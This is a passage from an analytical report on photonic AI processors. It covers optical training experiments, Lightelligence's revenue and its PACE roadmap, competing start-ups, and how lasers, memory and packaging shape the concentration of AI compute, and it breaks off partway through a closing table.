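A chip built at MIT avoids the backward pass altogether. Bandyopadhyay, Sludds and colleagues (2022), in *Single chip photonic deep neural network with accelerated training*, describe three 6 by 6 interferometer meshes with electro-optic nonlinear units between them, in which a photodiode's current tunes a microring. The signal stays optical from the first layer to the last. The chip has 132 adjustable settings, and each round of training works as follows:

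1. A computer shifts all 132 settings at once, each up or down at random by the same small amount.
2. The chip processes all 540 training examples, and the computer calculates the total error.
3. The computer reverses every shift, and the chip processes the examples again.
4. The computer moves the settings toward whichever version had the lower error, by an amount that depends on the difference.

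Testing the settings separately would take 264 passes through the training data instead of two. But a random direction is a poor substitute for the gradient, and in the worst case the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of settings. That is practical with 132 settings but probably not with billions.

The task was to recognize spoken vowels from six numbers that describe each sound. The chip reached over 96% accuracy on the training examples and 92.7% on 294 new ones. A digital network with the same number of weights also scored 92.7% on the new examples.

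MIT EECS's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency* emphasizes that the chip answers in less than half a nanosecond. At the estimated delay of 435 picoseconds, light could carry all 540 examples through the chip, one after another, in about a quarter of a microsecond. But slow heaters write the inputs, so the short delay saved little time in this experiment. The chip uses 9.8 picojoules per operation, most of it for the heaters. This total is equivalent to about 20 picojoules per MAC, 22 times the B200's figure.

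Ranjan and colleagues first trained their simulated chip's 1,796 weights in the ordinary way on a computer, then used 500 rounds of the same random-shift method to correct for simulated manufacturing flaws. The final accuracy on handwritten digits was 94.49%, compared with 97.45% for the flawless digital version. Using light only for the last adjustments seems sensible, because it leaves much less of the training to the random method.

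Fully forward mode, a training method that Xue and colleagues at Tsinghua University published in Nature in 2024, uses the gradient. In an optical system with suitable symmetry, error light sent in at the front behaves like error light sent backward, so the same light source and camera can handle both the data and the error. The team reported training optical networks with millions of parameters.

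Another group of methods trains each layer toward its own goal, so no error has to travel between layers. *Backpropagation-free Training of Deep Physical Neural Networks* (2023) describes such a method for hardware whose exact behavior is unknown. Guo and colleagues tested a related method in 2026, but only on a simulated photonic network.

### A billion-weight model and random feedback

Direct feedback alignment sends the final error to every layer through a fixed random matrix, instead of passing it back through the transposed weights. During training, the forward weights gradually adapt until the random feedback becomes useful. *Silicon Photonic Architecture for Training Deep Neural Networks with Direct Feedback Alignment* (Filipovich, Guo and colleagues, 2021) proposed doing this matrix multiplication with microrings, and described training a digit-recognition network using results measured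 on a chip.

In *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*, Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024) used the method on a far larger scale. In their optical unit, tiny mirrors encode the error in a laser beam, a cloudy material scatters the light, and a camera records the result. The scattering multiplies the error by a random matrix with up to a million inputs and two million outputs. The unit performs 1,500 TOPS on less than 30 watts, or at least 50 TOPS/W, but it can multiply only by the one matrix set by the material.

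The team used it to help train a language model with 1.07 billion weights, of which 330 million received the optical signal directly. A GPU did the rest, including the forward pass, the remaining gradients and the updates. The model learned to write in the format of a film script, but its dialogue made little sense. Training took about 20 hours, compared with about two hours for ordinary backpropagation. To keep the time down, the team limited the model to 24 tokens of context and about 1.2 million tokens of training text, roughly one token for every 900 weights.

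The method did better on climate prediction, where a model with 134 million weights was about as accurate as one trained with backpropagation. In a separate speed test on a network of 96 layers, each example took 13.09 milliseconds with the optical unit and 13.39 with backpropagation. However, the GPU ran the random-feedback method faster without the optical unit, by a factor of 50 when the random matrix was 1,000 by 1,000 and 1.9 when it was 10,000 by 10,000. The small lead over backpropagation therefore seems to come from the method rather than from light. Wang and colleagues expect the optical unit to be faster at larger sizes, because the scattering material stores the matrix without using any memory, while a GPU runs out of it.

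### The 272-parameter spiking system

A two-chip system from Xidian University in China, reported in March 2026, handles both the linear and the nonlinear steps with light. It is a spiking network, in which a neuron emits a brief pulse when its input passes a threshold. One chip is a 16 by 16 interferometer mesh, and the other is an array of lasers that produce the pulses. Together they have 272 trainable parameters and a delay of 320 picoseconds, according to *Photonic Chips Run Neural Networks Entirely in Light, With 320-Picosecond Latency* (2026).

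The team tested it on two standard control problems, CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Pendulum (swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there). Performance was 1.5% lower than in software on CartPole and 2% lower on Pendulum.

Nanowerk's headline, *Photonic chips enable real time learning in spiking neural networks* (2026), is misleading. The team trained the network in software, loaded it onto the chips, and then fine-tuned it in software to allow for manufacturing differences. The chips used light only to compute the trained network's decisions. The team plans a 128-channel version. In a related project, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues had to compress images to fit 16 channels, and reached 90% accuracy on handwritten digits (*Hardware-aware lightweight photonic spiking neural network for pattern classification*, 2026).

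### What training a frontier model would take

The 2024 review *Training of Physical Neural Networks* concludes that no method for training physical hardware has matched backpropagation in scale and performance. DeepSeek's two-year-old V3 model has 671 billion weights, about 5 billion times as many as the MIT chip and more than 600 times as many as the model Wang and colleagues trained.

Optical components are far too large to store that many weights, so a training machine would have to keep the weights in electronic memory and load a piece of each matrix at a time.

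Slow heaters would be less of a problem for such a machine than for one that answers users, because training processes very large batches. At the speeds in the earlier heater example, a core that processed a million tokens per load would compute 95% of the time. But the machine would have to store the activations for all those tokens until the backward pass, which takes about 4 gigabytes for a layer 4,096 numbers wide at one byte per number. The gradient step, a third of the arithmetic, multiplies errors by activations. Neither stays fixed, so this step needs a design that can write both matrices as light.

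Training would wear out phase-change weights. If 10,000 processors, each the size of Lightmatter's, shared V3's weights, each would have to reload its cores about 1,000 times for the forward pass and another 1,000 for the backward pass in each training step. Patches that survive a million to a hundred million writes would last about 500 to 49,000 steps, and a large training run can take hundreds of thousands.

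Low precision is harder to fix. A hybrid machine could keep a precise digital copy of the weights, as DeepSeek did, but the optics would still have to calculate gradients accurately enough for the updates to move the weights in the right direction. The phase errors in the Stanford experiment showed how much inaccurate gradients can harm the training of even a tiny network.

Large training runs also split each batch across thousands of chips, which average their gradients and then apply the same update. Digital chips with the same weights produce practically the same outputs, but analog chips don't, because each has its own flaws. A gradient measured on one optical chip partly reflects that chip's flaws, so the averaged update may not be ideal for any of the chips.

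On-chip training is valuable because it adapts a network to one particular device, but an AI company wants to train a model once and copy it to many thousands of machines. Hughes and colleagues recognized this in 2018 and made an exception for networks meant to be deployed as many identical copies. Digital training then needs to be done only once, so there is much less reason to train with light.

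### Learning at the sensor

Optical training makes the most sense when the data already arrives as light, the network is small and each device faces different conditions. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest applying it to lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and to receivers in optical communication links. A chip in these devices could process the light before it is converted to bits, preserving the phase information that an ordinary photodetector loses.

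A fiber link is a good example because the fiber distorts the signal, and the distortion can change over time. A receiver could compare a known test signal with what arrives and adjust a few hundred optical weights to correct the difference. Heaters would be fast enough to follow slow changes, and training would also correct for the chip's own flaws. Nobody would need to copy the weights to another device.

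The experiments so far support only part of this case. They show that small chips can learn and can compensate for their own flaws, but the chips' data came from a computer. The MIT chip's vowels, for instance, were numbers that electronics had to write onto the light. Digital chips are also strong competitors, because a network with a few hundred weights needs very little electronic hardware. The advantage of light would have to come from shorter delays or from avoiding fast converters, rather than from doing the arithmetic more efficiently.

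## How close are photonic processors to the market?

Customers can already buy photonic processors, but they buy very few, and mostly for research. Lightelligence, the only listed company that reports separate figures for optical processors and optical links, earns three times as much from links. Lightmatter, which built one of the most advanced optical processors, now sells interconnect instead.

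Company announcements often leave it unclear whether a processor has reached a customer, has worked only in a demonstration or is still just a plan. Stock exchange filings are a better guide because they show how much customers paid, and for what.

### What Lightelligence sells

Yichen Shen, lead author of the 2016 paper on running a neural network in an interferometer mesh, founded Lightelligence to build optical processors. The company listed in Hong Kong on April 28, 2026, and describes itself as the world's first listed company focused on silicon photonics chips for AI, according to KrASIA's *Lightelligence debuts in Hong Kong as optoelectronic computing gains traction*.

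Its legal name is Shanghai Xizhi Technology. In the first half of 2026 it earned RMB 79.8 million, or about $11 million, according to Shanghai Xizhi Technology's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Optical computing brought in RMB 19.1 million of this and interconnect RMB 60.7 million. The financial chapter of its draft prospectus, *財務資料*, gives the figures for earlier years:

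| Period | Interconnect, RMB million | Optical computing, RMB million | Computing's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 38.2 | 100% |
| 2024 | 47.0 | 13.2 | 22% |
| 2025 | 84.3 | 22.1 | 21% |
| First half of 2026 | 60.7 | 19.1 | 24% |

Computing revenue was higher in 2023 than in 2025, but RMB 33.6 million of the 2023 figure came from services such as consulting and prototypes. Products now make up nearly all computing revenue, which is progress, though from a very low base.

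More than half of Lightelligence's computing revenue in 2025 came from one RMB 11.86 million order for its first optical computing cluster, a server that combines several of its PACE 2 cards. The business chapter of the company's draft prospectus, *業務*, describes the buyer as a customer in blockchain research and development. The order also accounts for all the computing revenue that Lightelligence classes as "AI infrastructure" in the draft's summary, *概要*. The rest of the computing revenue came from research uses. Part of the cluster's price covered ordinary electronics, and the gross margin on computing products fell from 90% to 52% because the other parts of a cluster have lower margins than the PACE 2 cards.

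Sales growth in 2026 came from PACE 2 and from Gazelle, an evaluation kit with a matrix of only 2 by 8. Lightelligence supplied Gazelle for a Chinese student contest that attracted 150 teams from more than 60 universities. In July 2026 the company launched LightCube, a compact machine built around PACE 2, which it presents as proof that optical computing works outside the laboratory. LightCube's first application is the access-control system at Lightelligence's own offices, used by hundreds of employees. The company plans to use the machines next for AI tasks in its own chip design. These in-house uses are useful tests, but they don't show that anyone else wants to buy the product.

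Orders for 2026 and 2027 are also mostly for links. Seven customers have signed framework agreements or letters of intent worth RMB 445 million, some of which are not legally binding. Only one, worth RMB 20 million, is for optical computing.

Neither business is close to paying for itself. Lightelligence spent RMB 350 million on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than four times its revenue. Its reported loss of RMB 3.26 billion is misleading, because RMB 2.92 billion of it reflects a rise in the value of investors' preferred shares and similar instruments, which cost the company no cash. Without this and a few other items, the loss was RMB 147 million. In 2025, the company earned RMB 106 million from customers and received RMB 192 million in other income, mainly government grants.

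### What PACE 3 would have to do

Lightelligence expects its next processor, PACE 3, to be the first that it sells in large numbers. Its optical matrix measures 256 by 256, with four times as many weights as PACE 2. The schedule is:

- **Early 2025:** Lightelligence began development.
- **Mid-2026:** It sent the optical and electronic chips for manufacture. The optical chip had come back by August, but tests of the whole system were still ahead.
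- **First half of 2027:** It plans to give customers engineering samples.
- **About 2029 to 2031:** It expects wider commercial use of the PACE series, if performance, stability and programmability are good enough.

PACE 3 is meant for decode, the stage when a language model writes its answer. According to the business chapter, demand for decode is growing fast, users notice delays, and other companies are bringing out separate chips for prefill and decode. Decode is still a surprising choice for an optical processor, because it is limited mainly by memory rather than arithmetic.

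Lightelligence recognizes the problem and plans to put fast memory in the same package as the optical chip. That could make PACE 3 a good decode processor. But the improvement would come mainly from the memory, and a digital chip could use the same memory without lasers or converters.

The choice makes more sense given the chip's limited peak speed. PACE 2 runs at 1 billion cycles per second. At that rate, a 256 by 256 matrix would perform 131 TOPS, about one fifteenth of the H100's 8-bit speed. A low peak matters less in decode, where even a GPU's arithmetic circuits are mostly idle.

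Loading the weights could be harder. PACE 3 would hold as many weights as Lightmatter's processor, so a model with 8 billion weights would need about 122,000 refills per token or batch. If each refill took 1 microsecond, a single core would produce about eight tokens per second for each user, compared with about 125 on an A100. To match that speed, PACE 3 would need much faster weight changes, many cards working together, or a large contribution from its electronic arithmetic circuits. Lightelligence plans to link cards optically and to use both optical and electronic arithmetic. Anyone testing the samples will therefore need to know how many of the multiplications are done with light.

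### A forecast from the company's own consultant

The research firm Frost & Sullivan estimates that optical processors made up less than 0.5% of China's AI inference chips in 2025 and will reach 20% by 2040. Lightelligence cites these figures in its prospectus, and *概要* (2026), the summary in the prospectus's final version, names Frost & Sullivan as the company's industry consultant. This is normal for a stock market listing, but the forecast still comes from a firm working for a company with an interest in high numbers.

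Frost & Sullivan's figures for the Chinese market in RMB show how much growth this would take:

| Year | Optical computing products | Optical links within GPU clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 64 million | 5.7 billion |
| 2030 | 1.5 billion | 180.5 billion |
| 2031 | 2.5 billion | 270.4 billion |
| 2036 | 34.8 billion | – |

The market for optical computing would have to grow about 550-fold in 11 years. Even in 2030, it would be less than 1% the size of the market for links. Sales of RMB 64 million would be 0.5% of a RMB 12.7 billion market, and China almost certainly spends far more than that on inference chips, so the starting share is probably well below 0.5%.

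Lightelligence's own outlook is more cautious than the 20% figure suggests. It expects optical and electronic computing to coexist at scale only after about 2035, and it expects links to bring in most of its revenue until 2027. The interim results repeat a warning required by Hong Kong's listing rules that it is still a "Pre-Commercial Company" and may never earn enough to lose that label. The prospectus identifies four main risks:

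- Lightelligence has a short history and hasn't proved that it can manufacture on a large scale.
- Customers may not want the products, or the company may misjudge demand.
- It could lose key managers and engineers.
- It has made large losses and may not become profitable.

These risks apply to the whole company, including links, which already have large customers. For optical processors, the first two are more serious.

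### Why Lightmatter and Lightelligence turned to links

Lightmatter's processor ran standard neural networks accurately but used several times as much energy per operation as a GPU. The company now sells Passage, a line of optical interconnects for other companies' chips.

In the financial chapter, Lightelligence explains that it moved to links because large-scale optical computing needs a more mature industry, while links let it earn money from the same core technology sooner. The same reason probably applies to Lightmatter. More than half of Lightelligence's patents cover both computing and links. PACE 2 contains more than 40,000 optical components, about 1,000 times as many as the chip in a typical optical module, so a team that can build an optical processor already has many of the skills needed for links.

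Optical links are also much easier to sell than optical processors. A data center that buys links can keep its GPUs, software and models, and can measure the benefit as more bandwidth or less power. An optical processor has to beat the GPU at what it does best, and the customer has to trust the results of an analog calculation. A link, by contrast, carries digital data, which the receiver can check for errors.

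Demand for optical links comes from the growth of GPU clusters, so GPU sales can help the link business. But GPUs also compete with optical processors. A company that sells both links and optical processors therefore has a good reason to put links first, even if its engineers still believe in optical computing.

Lightelligence ranks second in China for links that join GPUs into one tightly connected system, but Caixin Global's *Optical interconnect maker Lightelligence files for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) reports that it had only 1.4% of that market in 2025, while Huawei had 98.4%.

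The French company LightOn built light-scattering units of the kind that Wang and colleagues used to help train a language model, and offered them to researchers and companies. It has since left optical hardware and now sells generative AI software that runs on ordinary chips. The units had a commercial weakness, since language models need to multiply by learned matrices and the scattering material can't be programmed with them.

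### Lumai, Q.ANT and Ceres

Other companies still put processors first. The table separates what they and Lightelligence have delivered from what they have shown or promised:

| Product | Shipped or installed | Demonstrated | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightelligence's PACE series | PACE 2 cards and one large cluster order | LightCube in the company's own offices | PACE 3 samples in the first half of 2027 |
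| Lumai's Iris Nova | Deployment at a UK research agency | Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights | Up to 90% less energy |
| Q.ANT's servers | First-generation machine at a German computing center | An image generator and a time-series model on the second generation | Wider sales of the second generation |
| Ceres | – | – | A 256 by 256 matrix at about 70 watts, with a gain of up to 100 times |

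Lumai's deployment is at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research. ARIA is well placed to test an unusual machine, and its results could be more informative than Lumai's own demonstration. But a research agency buys for different reasons than a cloud company, which would want to know the cost per token. A repeat order from a cloud company would be much stronger evidence of a market.

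Lumai's published design suits prefill, whereas Lightelligence's PACE 3 is for decode. The energy figures for memory given earlier suggest that prefill is the better use of optical processors. If prefill and decode increasingly run on different chips, as Lightelligence expects, an optical prefill processor would only need to be good at prefill.

Q.ANT has gone further in delivering machines to outside users. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich received a Q.ANT server in July 2025. Such centers often install experimental hardware so that researchers can learn to program it, without expecting it to replace their GPUs. The image generator Q.ANT demonstrated in 2026 was a more relevant test than simple arithmetic, but the model was small.

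For Ceres, the published figures are specifications, and the claimed gain of up to 100 times doesn't name the system used for comparison. The other figures allow a rough check. A 256 by 256 matrix performs 131,072 operations per cycle:

1. At 1 billion cycles per second, this comes to 131 TOPS, or 1.9 TOPS/W at 70 watts.
2. To match the 4.5 TOPS/W of the best recent GPUs, Ceres would need 2.4 billion cycles per second, which is feasible.
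3. To be 100 times as efficient as those GPUs, it would need 240 billion cycles per second, or 24 wavelengths at 10 billion each.

The last option would need 6,144 output channels. 8-bit ADCs for these channels would draw nearly 800 watts by the converter figures given earlier, more than ten times the stated total. If the claim is about energy efficiency, the comparison must be with something much less efficient than a current GPU, or the figure must leave out much of the machine. The claim could also be about delay on a small task, where optical processors have performed better.

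Ceres uses a 180-nanometer manufacturing process, which dates from around 1999. Optical components don't need the smallest features, so an older process can keep costs down and give a small company more factories to choose from. But the older process doesn't make the converters or memory more efficient.

### Yield, packaging and software

Lightelligence names three obstacles to selling PACE 3: manufacturing, immature software and cautious customers. The manufacturing problem starts with yield, the share of finished chips that work. If each optical component had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal defect, and one defect ruined the chip, 67% of PACE 2 chips would work, since each has 40,000 components. PACE 2 has 2.5 times as many components as PACE. If the number grows by the same factor again, PACE 3 would have about 100,000 components, and only 37% of its chips would work at the same defect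 rate.

Real yields could be better or worse, and none of these companies publishes them. Engineers can correct many small flaws through calibration, and a network may tolerate a few bad weights. But PACE 2's chip already covers 600 square millimeters, about three quarters of the area of an H100. Large chips are more likely to contain a defect, and fewer of them fit on each wafer.

Packaging adds further losses. PACE 2's optical chip connects to its electronic chip through thousands of tiny metal bumps, and a precisely aligned array of optical fibers brings in light from an external laser. A bad joint can waste both chips even if each one works. PACE 3 adds memory to the package, which is another step that can fail. Lightelligence has also moved production to new factories in mainland China, which may require extra test runs.

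The software problem is less visible but may last longer. GPU programmers can draw on many years of libraries, tools and solved problems. PACE 2 can run ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, and Llama 2, a language model from 2023, but customers would want to run new models, often within days of release. Each one may need new code to divide the work between light and electronics, and new tests of whether analog errors harm its results.

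Lightelligence is writing compilers and training developers, and its tools work with standard AI software. But it had only 257 full-time employees at the end of 2025, and outside programmers have little reason to learn a processor that few people own, which customers have little reason to buy without good software. Student contests and university sales are a sensible start, though they will take years to produce many experienced programmers.

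### GPUs keep improving

A photonic processor that looks competitive when its designers start work can be far behind by the time they finish. The business chapter gives PACE an efficiency of 2.38 TOPS/W, including the external laser. The table compares Lightelligence's processors with Nvidia's, using rated peaks for 8-bit numbers for the GPUs. The speeds for PACE 2 and PACE 3 assume 1 billion cycles per second:

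| Processor | Introduced | Peak TOPS | TOPS/W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 624 | 1.6 |
| PACE | 2021 | 8.2 | 2.4 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 2,000 | 2.8 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 4,500 | 4.5 |
| PACE 2 | 2025 | 33 | – |
| PACE 3 | Samples planned for 2027 | 131 | – |

When PACE came out, it was more efficient on paper than Nvidia's best chip, although the comparison favors PACE because its inputs can only be 0 or 1. Nvidia overtook it within a year, and the B200 is nearly twice as efficient as PACE. When PACE 3 reaches customers, it will compete with chips newer than any in the table.

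Photonic processors look slightly better on peak speed. Lightelligence quadruples the size of its matrix with each generation, and PACE 3 should be 16 times as fast as PACE. The A100's successors improved by a factor of seven in four years. But a B200 would still be about 34 times as fast as PACE 3, so at these rates the optical processor would take many years to catch up.

GPU makers can also adopt many of the improvements that would help optical processors, including better memory, lower precision and optical links. An optical processor company gains a lasting advantage only from the optical matrix, which its competitors can't copy.

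### The companies' best reply

Lightelligence plans to pair its optical cards with GPUs or other electronic chips, and doesn't claim that the cards will replace GPUs. The electronic chip would handle control, nonlinear functions and general computing, and pass suitable matrix multiplications to the optical card. The draft summary compares this to the early days of GPUs, which began as graphics chips working alongside ordinary processors and later took over much of the parallel arithmetic. By this reasoning, an optical card could justify its price by doing one common job well enough, even if it isn't better than a GPU at everything.

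The comparison with early graphics chips is helpful, but those chips brought a large benefit from the start because ordinary processors were poor at graphics. Optical cards have to compete with GPUs, which are already very good at matrix multiplication. They also have to save more time and energy than the system uses to send data to the card and back.

A stronger argument is that optical processors can improve without smaller transistors. A larger matrix performs more multiplications per conversion, and factories with older equipment can make the optical part. Transistors are getting harder and more expensive to shrink, so optical designs could become more competitive even if they are behind today. The main uncertainty is whether engineers can build much larger matrices before optical loss and manufacturing defects cancel the benefit.

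Selling links also gives these companies time to find out. About 60% of Lightelligence's research and development staff worked on computing at the end of 2025, although computing brought in only a fifth of its revenue. The company planned to spend about HK$793 million from its listing on developing each of the two businesses. It had RMB 2.86 billion in cash and similar assets in June 2026. If it uses RMB 39.3 million a month, as its final prospectus assumed, this would last until about mid-2032. That is long enough to bring PACE 3 to market, but to keep going until 2035 the company would need profits from links or more money from investors.

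## Would photonic chips spread AI compute more widely?

Photonic processors alone probably wouldn't spread AI compute much more widely. An optical core replaces part of a chip's logic, but logic makes up a small share of an AI chip's cost and wasn't the main limit on supply in 2025. A photonic machine would still need memory and packaging, which a few companies control. It would also need lasers, and two companies make most of the lasers that data centers use for fast links.

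AI compute is concentrated when a few companies or countries control the chips or any step needed to make or run them. A new technology can spread control of one step more widely and leave the rest as they were, so the effect of photonics depends on which steps it changes.

### Chip design and software

Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Google is the main buyer that doesn't depend on Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds about 25% of all compute sold since 2022, and that its own chips, called TPUs, supply around three quarters of that. The other large cloud companies rely mostly on Nvidia.

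Google managed this by designing a chip, writing the software for it and having enough work of its own to keep the chip in use. A photonic company would need all three, and a better way to multiply matrices is only part of designing a chip. If the company sells a card that works alongside a GPU, as Lightelligence plans to, its customers may keep buying Nvidia's chips.

The customers are concentrated too. Epoch AI notes Nvidia's disclosure that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-center revenue. A photonic company would need some of the same buyers to sell in large volumes. Lightelligence already depends on a few customers, who mostly buy its links. Wallstreetcn's *No. 1 Market Share, 100 Million Yuan Revenue* (2026) reports that five customers provided about 80% of its revenue from 2023 to 2025, and that its investors include the internet companies Tencent and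 Baidu. A successful photonic processor could therefore weaken Nvidia without weakening the biggest buyers.

### Factories and lithography

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity for 3- and 5-nanometer chips, according to Epoch AI. Making these chips relies on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier. Photonics could reduce concentration most directly in these two parts of the supply chain.

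Optical circuits don't need such fine patterns because the wavelength of light is too long. Many photonic chips use infrared light with a wavelength of 1,550 nanometers, which shrinks to about 440 nanometers inside silicon. A silicon waveguide has to be roughly that wide to confine the light well, so a factory gains little from printing much smaller features. Newer machines can still help by making smoother edges, which scatter less light.

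CSIS's *Controlling Light*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, gives two examples of photonic chips made with older processes. Lightmatter made its optical chips with a 90-nanometer process and their electronics with a 12-nanometer one. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC reportedly made Tsinghua's ACCEL chip with a 180-nanometer process, the same generation that Ceres uses. Many more companies can run such processes than can make 5-nanometer chips, and ASML's competitors Nikon and Canon also sell suitable lithography machines.

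The electronics are harder to move to old factories, because converters and control circuits use less power when made with newer processes. A company that made its optics in an old factory might therefore still need TSMC for its electronics.

Shortages of memory and packaging, not advanced logic, held back AI chip production in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's HBM supply and of TSMC's advanced packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced logic chips. If optical cores had replaced all of that logic, TSMC could have made more chips for phones and computers, but the memory and packaging shortages would have remained.

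### Memory and packaging

AI chip designers spent about $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024. Over this period, Epoch AI found that memory took a growing share of the total:

| Component | Share at the start | Share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 52% | 63% |
| Advanced packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Logic chips | 13–14% | 13–14% |
| Other parts, such as power delivery | 15% | 9% |

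Removing the logic chip would therefore cut component costs by at most 14%. An optical processor would save less, because it needs an optical chip, lasers, converters and electronic control circuits. Nvidia's prices also include its profit, on top of component costs. A photonic rival could undercut Nvidia by accepting a lower profit, but so could a rival with an electronic chip.

Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make HBM. An optical core doesn't reduce the need for it, since every weight still has to come from electronic memory. Lightelligence's plan to put fast memory in PACE 3's package could increase competition for memory.

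TSMC also essentially controls CoWoS, the packaging method that most leading AI chips use. It places the logic chip and the stacks of memory side by side on a thin piece of silicon with very dense wiring. Ordinary packaging can't make enough connections between them, according to Epoch AI. Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* estimates that Nvidia has secured about 650,000 CoWoS wafers, roughly half of the expected output for 2026, which leaves every other company with a complex AI chip to share the rest.

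This shortage is easing. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, from the newsletter techsoda, cites a projection that the gap between CoWoS supply and demand will narrow from about 20% in early 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year. If packaging and memory became plentiful and advanced logic became scarce, replacing logic with optics would be worth more. The 12% figure suggests such a logic shortage is some way off, because AI companies could still outbid phone makers for a larger share of TSMC's output.

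Optical links have a better chance than optical processors of making the memory layer less concentrated. The American start-up Volantis raised $88 million in October 2026 and plans to use light to connect its processors to a large pool of memory chips, according to Photonics Online's *Volantis Raises $88M Series A To Demolish The AI Memory Wall*. Adding memory chips would increase speed as well as capacity, and the system could use cheaper memory that sits outside the processor's package. Buyers would then depend less on HBM, and perhaps less on CoWoS too.

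Volantis says its links will use less than 1 picojoule per bit. That figure leaves out the energy the memory chips need, so it isn't directly comparable to the roughly 13 picojoules it takes to read a bit from an A100's HBM. The company plans to deliver its first system in 2027.

### Lasers, the new bottleneck

Silicon can guide, split and modulate light, but it is very poor at producing it because an electron that loses energy in silicon usually gives off heat instead of a photon. Indium phosphide turns electricity into light efficiently at the wavelengths that silicon photonics uses. The silicon optical systems of Nvidia, Broadcom, Marvell and Cisco therefore all need indium phosphide lasers, according to 许's *InP短缺将比内存更严峻*, a Chinese news report from the summer of 2026.

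Two American companies, Lumentum and Coherent, hold most of the world's indium phosphide capacity, as James (2026), in *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material*, reports. On March 2, 2026, Nvidia announced that it was investing $2 billion in each of them. The agreement with Lumentum, described by NVIDIA (2026), has three other important terms:

- Nvidia commits to buying several billion dollars' worth of products.
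- It receives rights to future capacity for advanced laser components.
- The agreement is nonexclusive, so Lumentum can still sell to others.

The terms for Coherent in NVIDIA (2026) are much the same, but the capacity rights also cover optical networking products. Both companies will use some of the money to expand manufacturing in the United States.

Nvidia made these investments to secure optical links for its own systems. They should also increase total supply, which helps every buyer. But neither announcement gives the amount of capacity Nvidia has reserved, and in a shortage, reserved capacity protects a buyer far more than a promise that other customers may also place orders. A photonic processor company that needs indium phosphide lasers could therefore have to wait behind Nvidia, the company it is trying to displace.

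The shortage is severe. In the summer of 2026, Lumentum was running five indium phosphide factories and shipping over 30% less than its customers wanted. By October the company had sold out until early 2029, its chief executive, Michael Hurlston, told Bloomberg. 张, reporting on the interview in *Lumentum CEO：公司光学器件售罄至2029年*, wrote that the company couldn't meet about 70% of near-term demand for some products. Supply was still tight in late November, when *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom* (Uko, 2026) described pressure on the whole supply chain.

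Hurlston estimates that building new capacity will take three to five years, even though large cloud companies have offered to help pay for it. Indium phosphide wafers are also small, typically 2 to 4 inches across, compared with 12 inches for silicon. A 12-inch wafer has nine times the area of a 4-inch wafer and 36 times that of a 2-inch wafer, so a factory has to process many more indium phosphide wafers to make the same area of chips.

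Optical processors could need far more lasers than links do. Lightmatter's processor gives a rough idea of the scale, because it uses 1.6 watts of light to perform 65.5 TOPS:

1. An H100 performs about 2,000 TOPS. At the same ratio, an optical processor of that speed would need about 49 watts of light.
2. If each laser supplied 100 milliwatts, it would need about 490 lasers.
3. Matching a million H100s would take about 490 million lasers.

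A million H100s is about a twentieth of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. According to 许's report, Hurlston said telecom companies order lasers by the hundred, while Nvidia and the cloud companies want them by the hundreds of millions. Replacing a twentieth of that compute with photonic chips could therefore take about as many lasers as Nvidia and the cloud companies want, a demand that is already overwhelming suppliers. Stronger lasers or a more efficient optical design would reduce the number.

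Some designs can avoid indium phosphide. Volantis plans to use tiny gallium arsenide lasers, which have a separate supply chain, and Microsoft's analog computer uses LEDs. But designs that rely on light waves staying in step need high-quality laser light, so an LED can't simply replace the laser in an interferometer mesh.

Two other steps could become bottlenecks, although the evidence is weaker. Some of the fastest modulators use lithium niobate, which ordinary chip factories tend to keep out because lithium can contaminate their equipment. A company that relies on it would need a specialized factory. Factories that make silicon optical circuits could also run short of capacity, even if they use old equipment, because a factory needs a tested process for optical parts before it can accept orders. These factories would have good reason to serve makers of links first. Frost & Sullivan estimates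 that the Chinese market for links within GPU clusters was about 90 times as large as the market for optical computing products in 2025.

### Who owns and who uses the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The leading AI laboratories are not always the owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each one used in December 2025, measured in the equivalent number of H100s, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes who provided it:

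| Laboratory | Compute used | Main owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | SpaceXAI |

The figures for DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain because neither parent company reveals how it divides its chips between research and other products. The five estimates total about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the roughly 16 million in operation at the time. Recommendation systems, smaller AI companies and other cloud customers used most of the rest.

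Even with photonic processors, getting on this list still requires buying the machines, putting them in a building and supplying the electricity. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the large cloud companies will make $770 billion in capital investments in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027.

### Three ways light could change the market

Light could take over only the links between chips, or some of the arithmetic in inference, or most of the arithmetic in AI. The evidence is good for the first case and gets steadily weaker for the other two:

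| Light's role | Who gains | Who loses | What stays scarce | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connects electronic chips | Laser makers, Nvidia, large cloud companies | Makers of copper cables, small buyers of lasers | Memory, packaging, lasers | Contracts and sales in 2026 |
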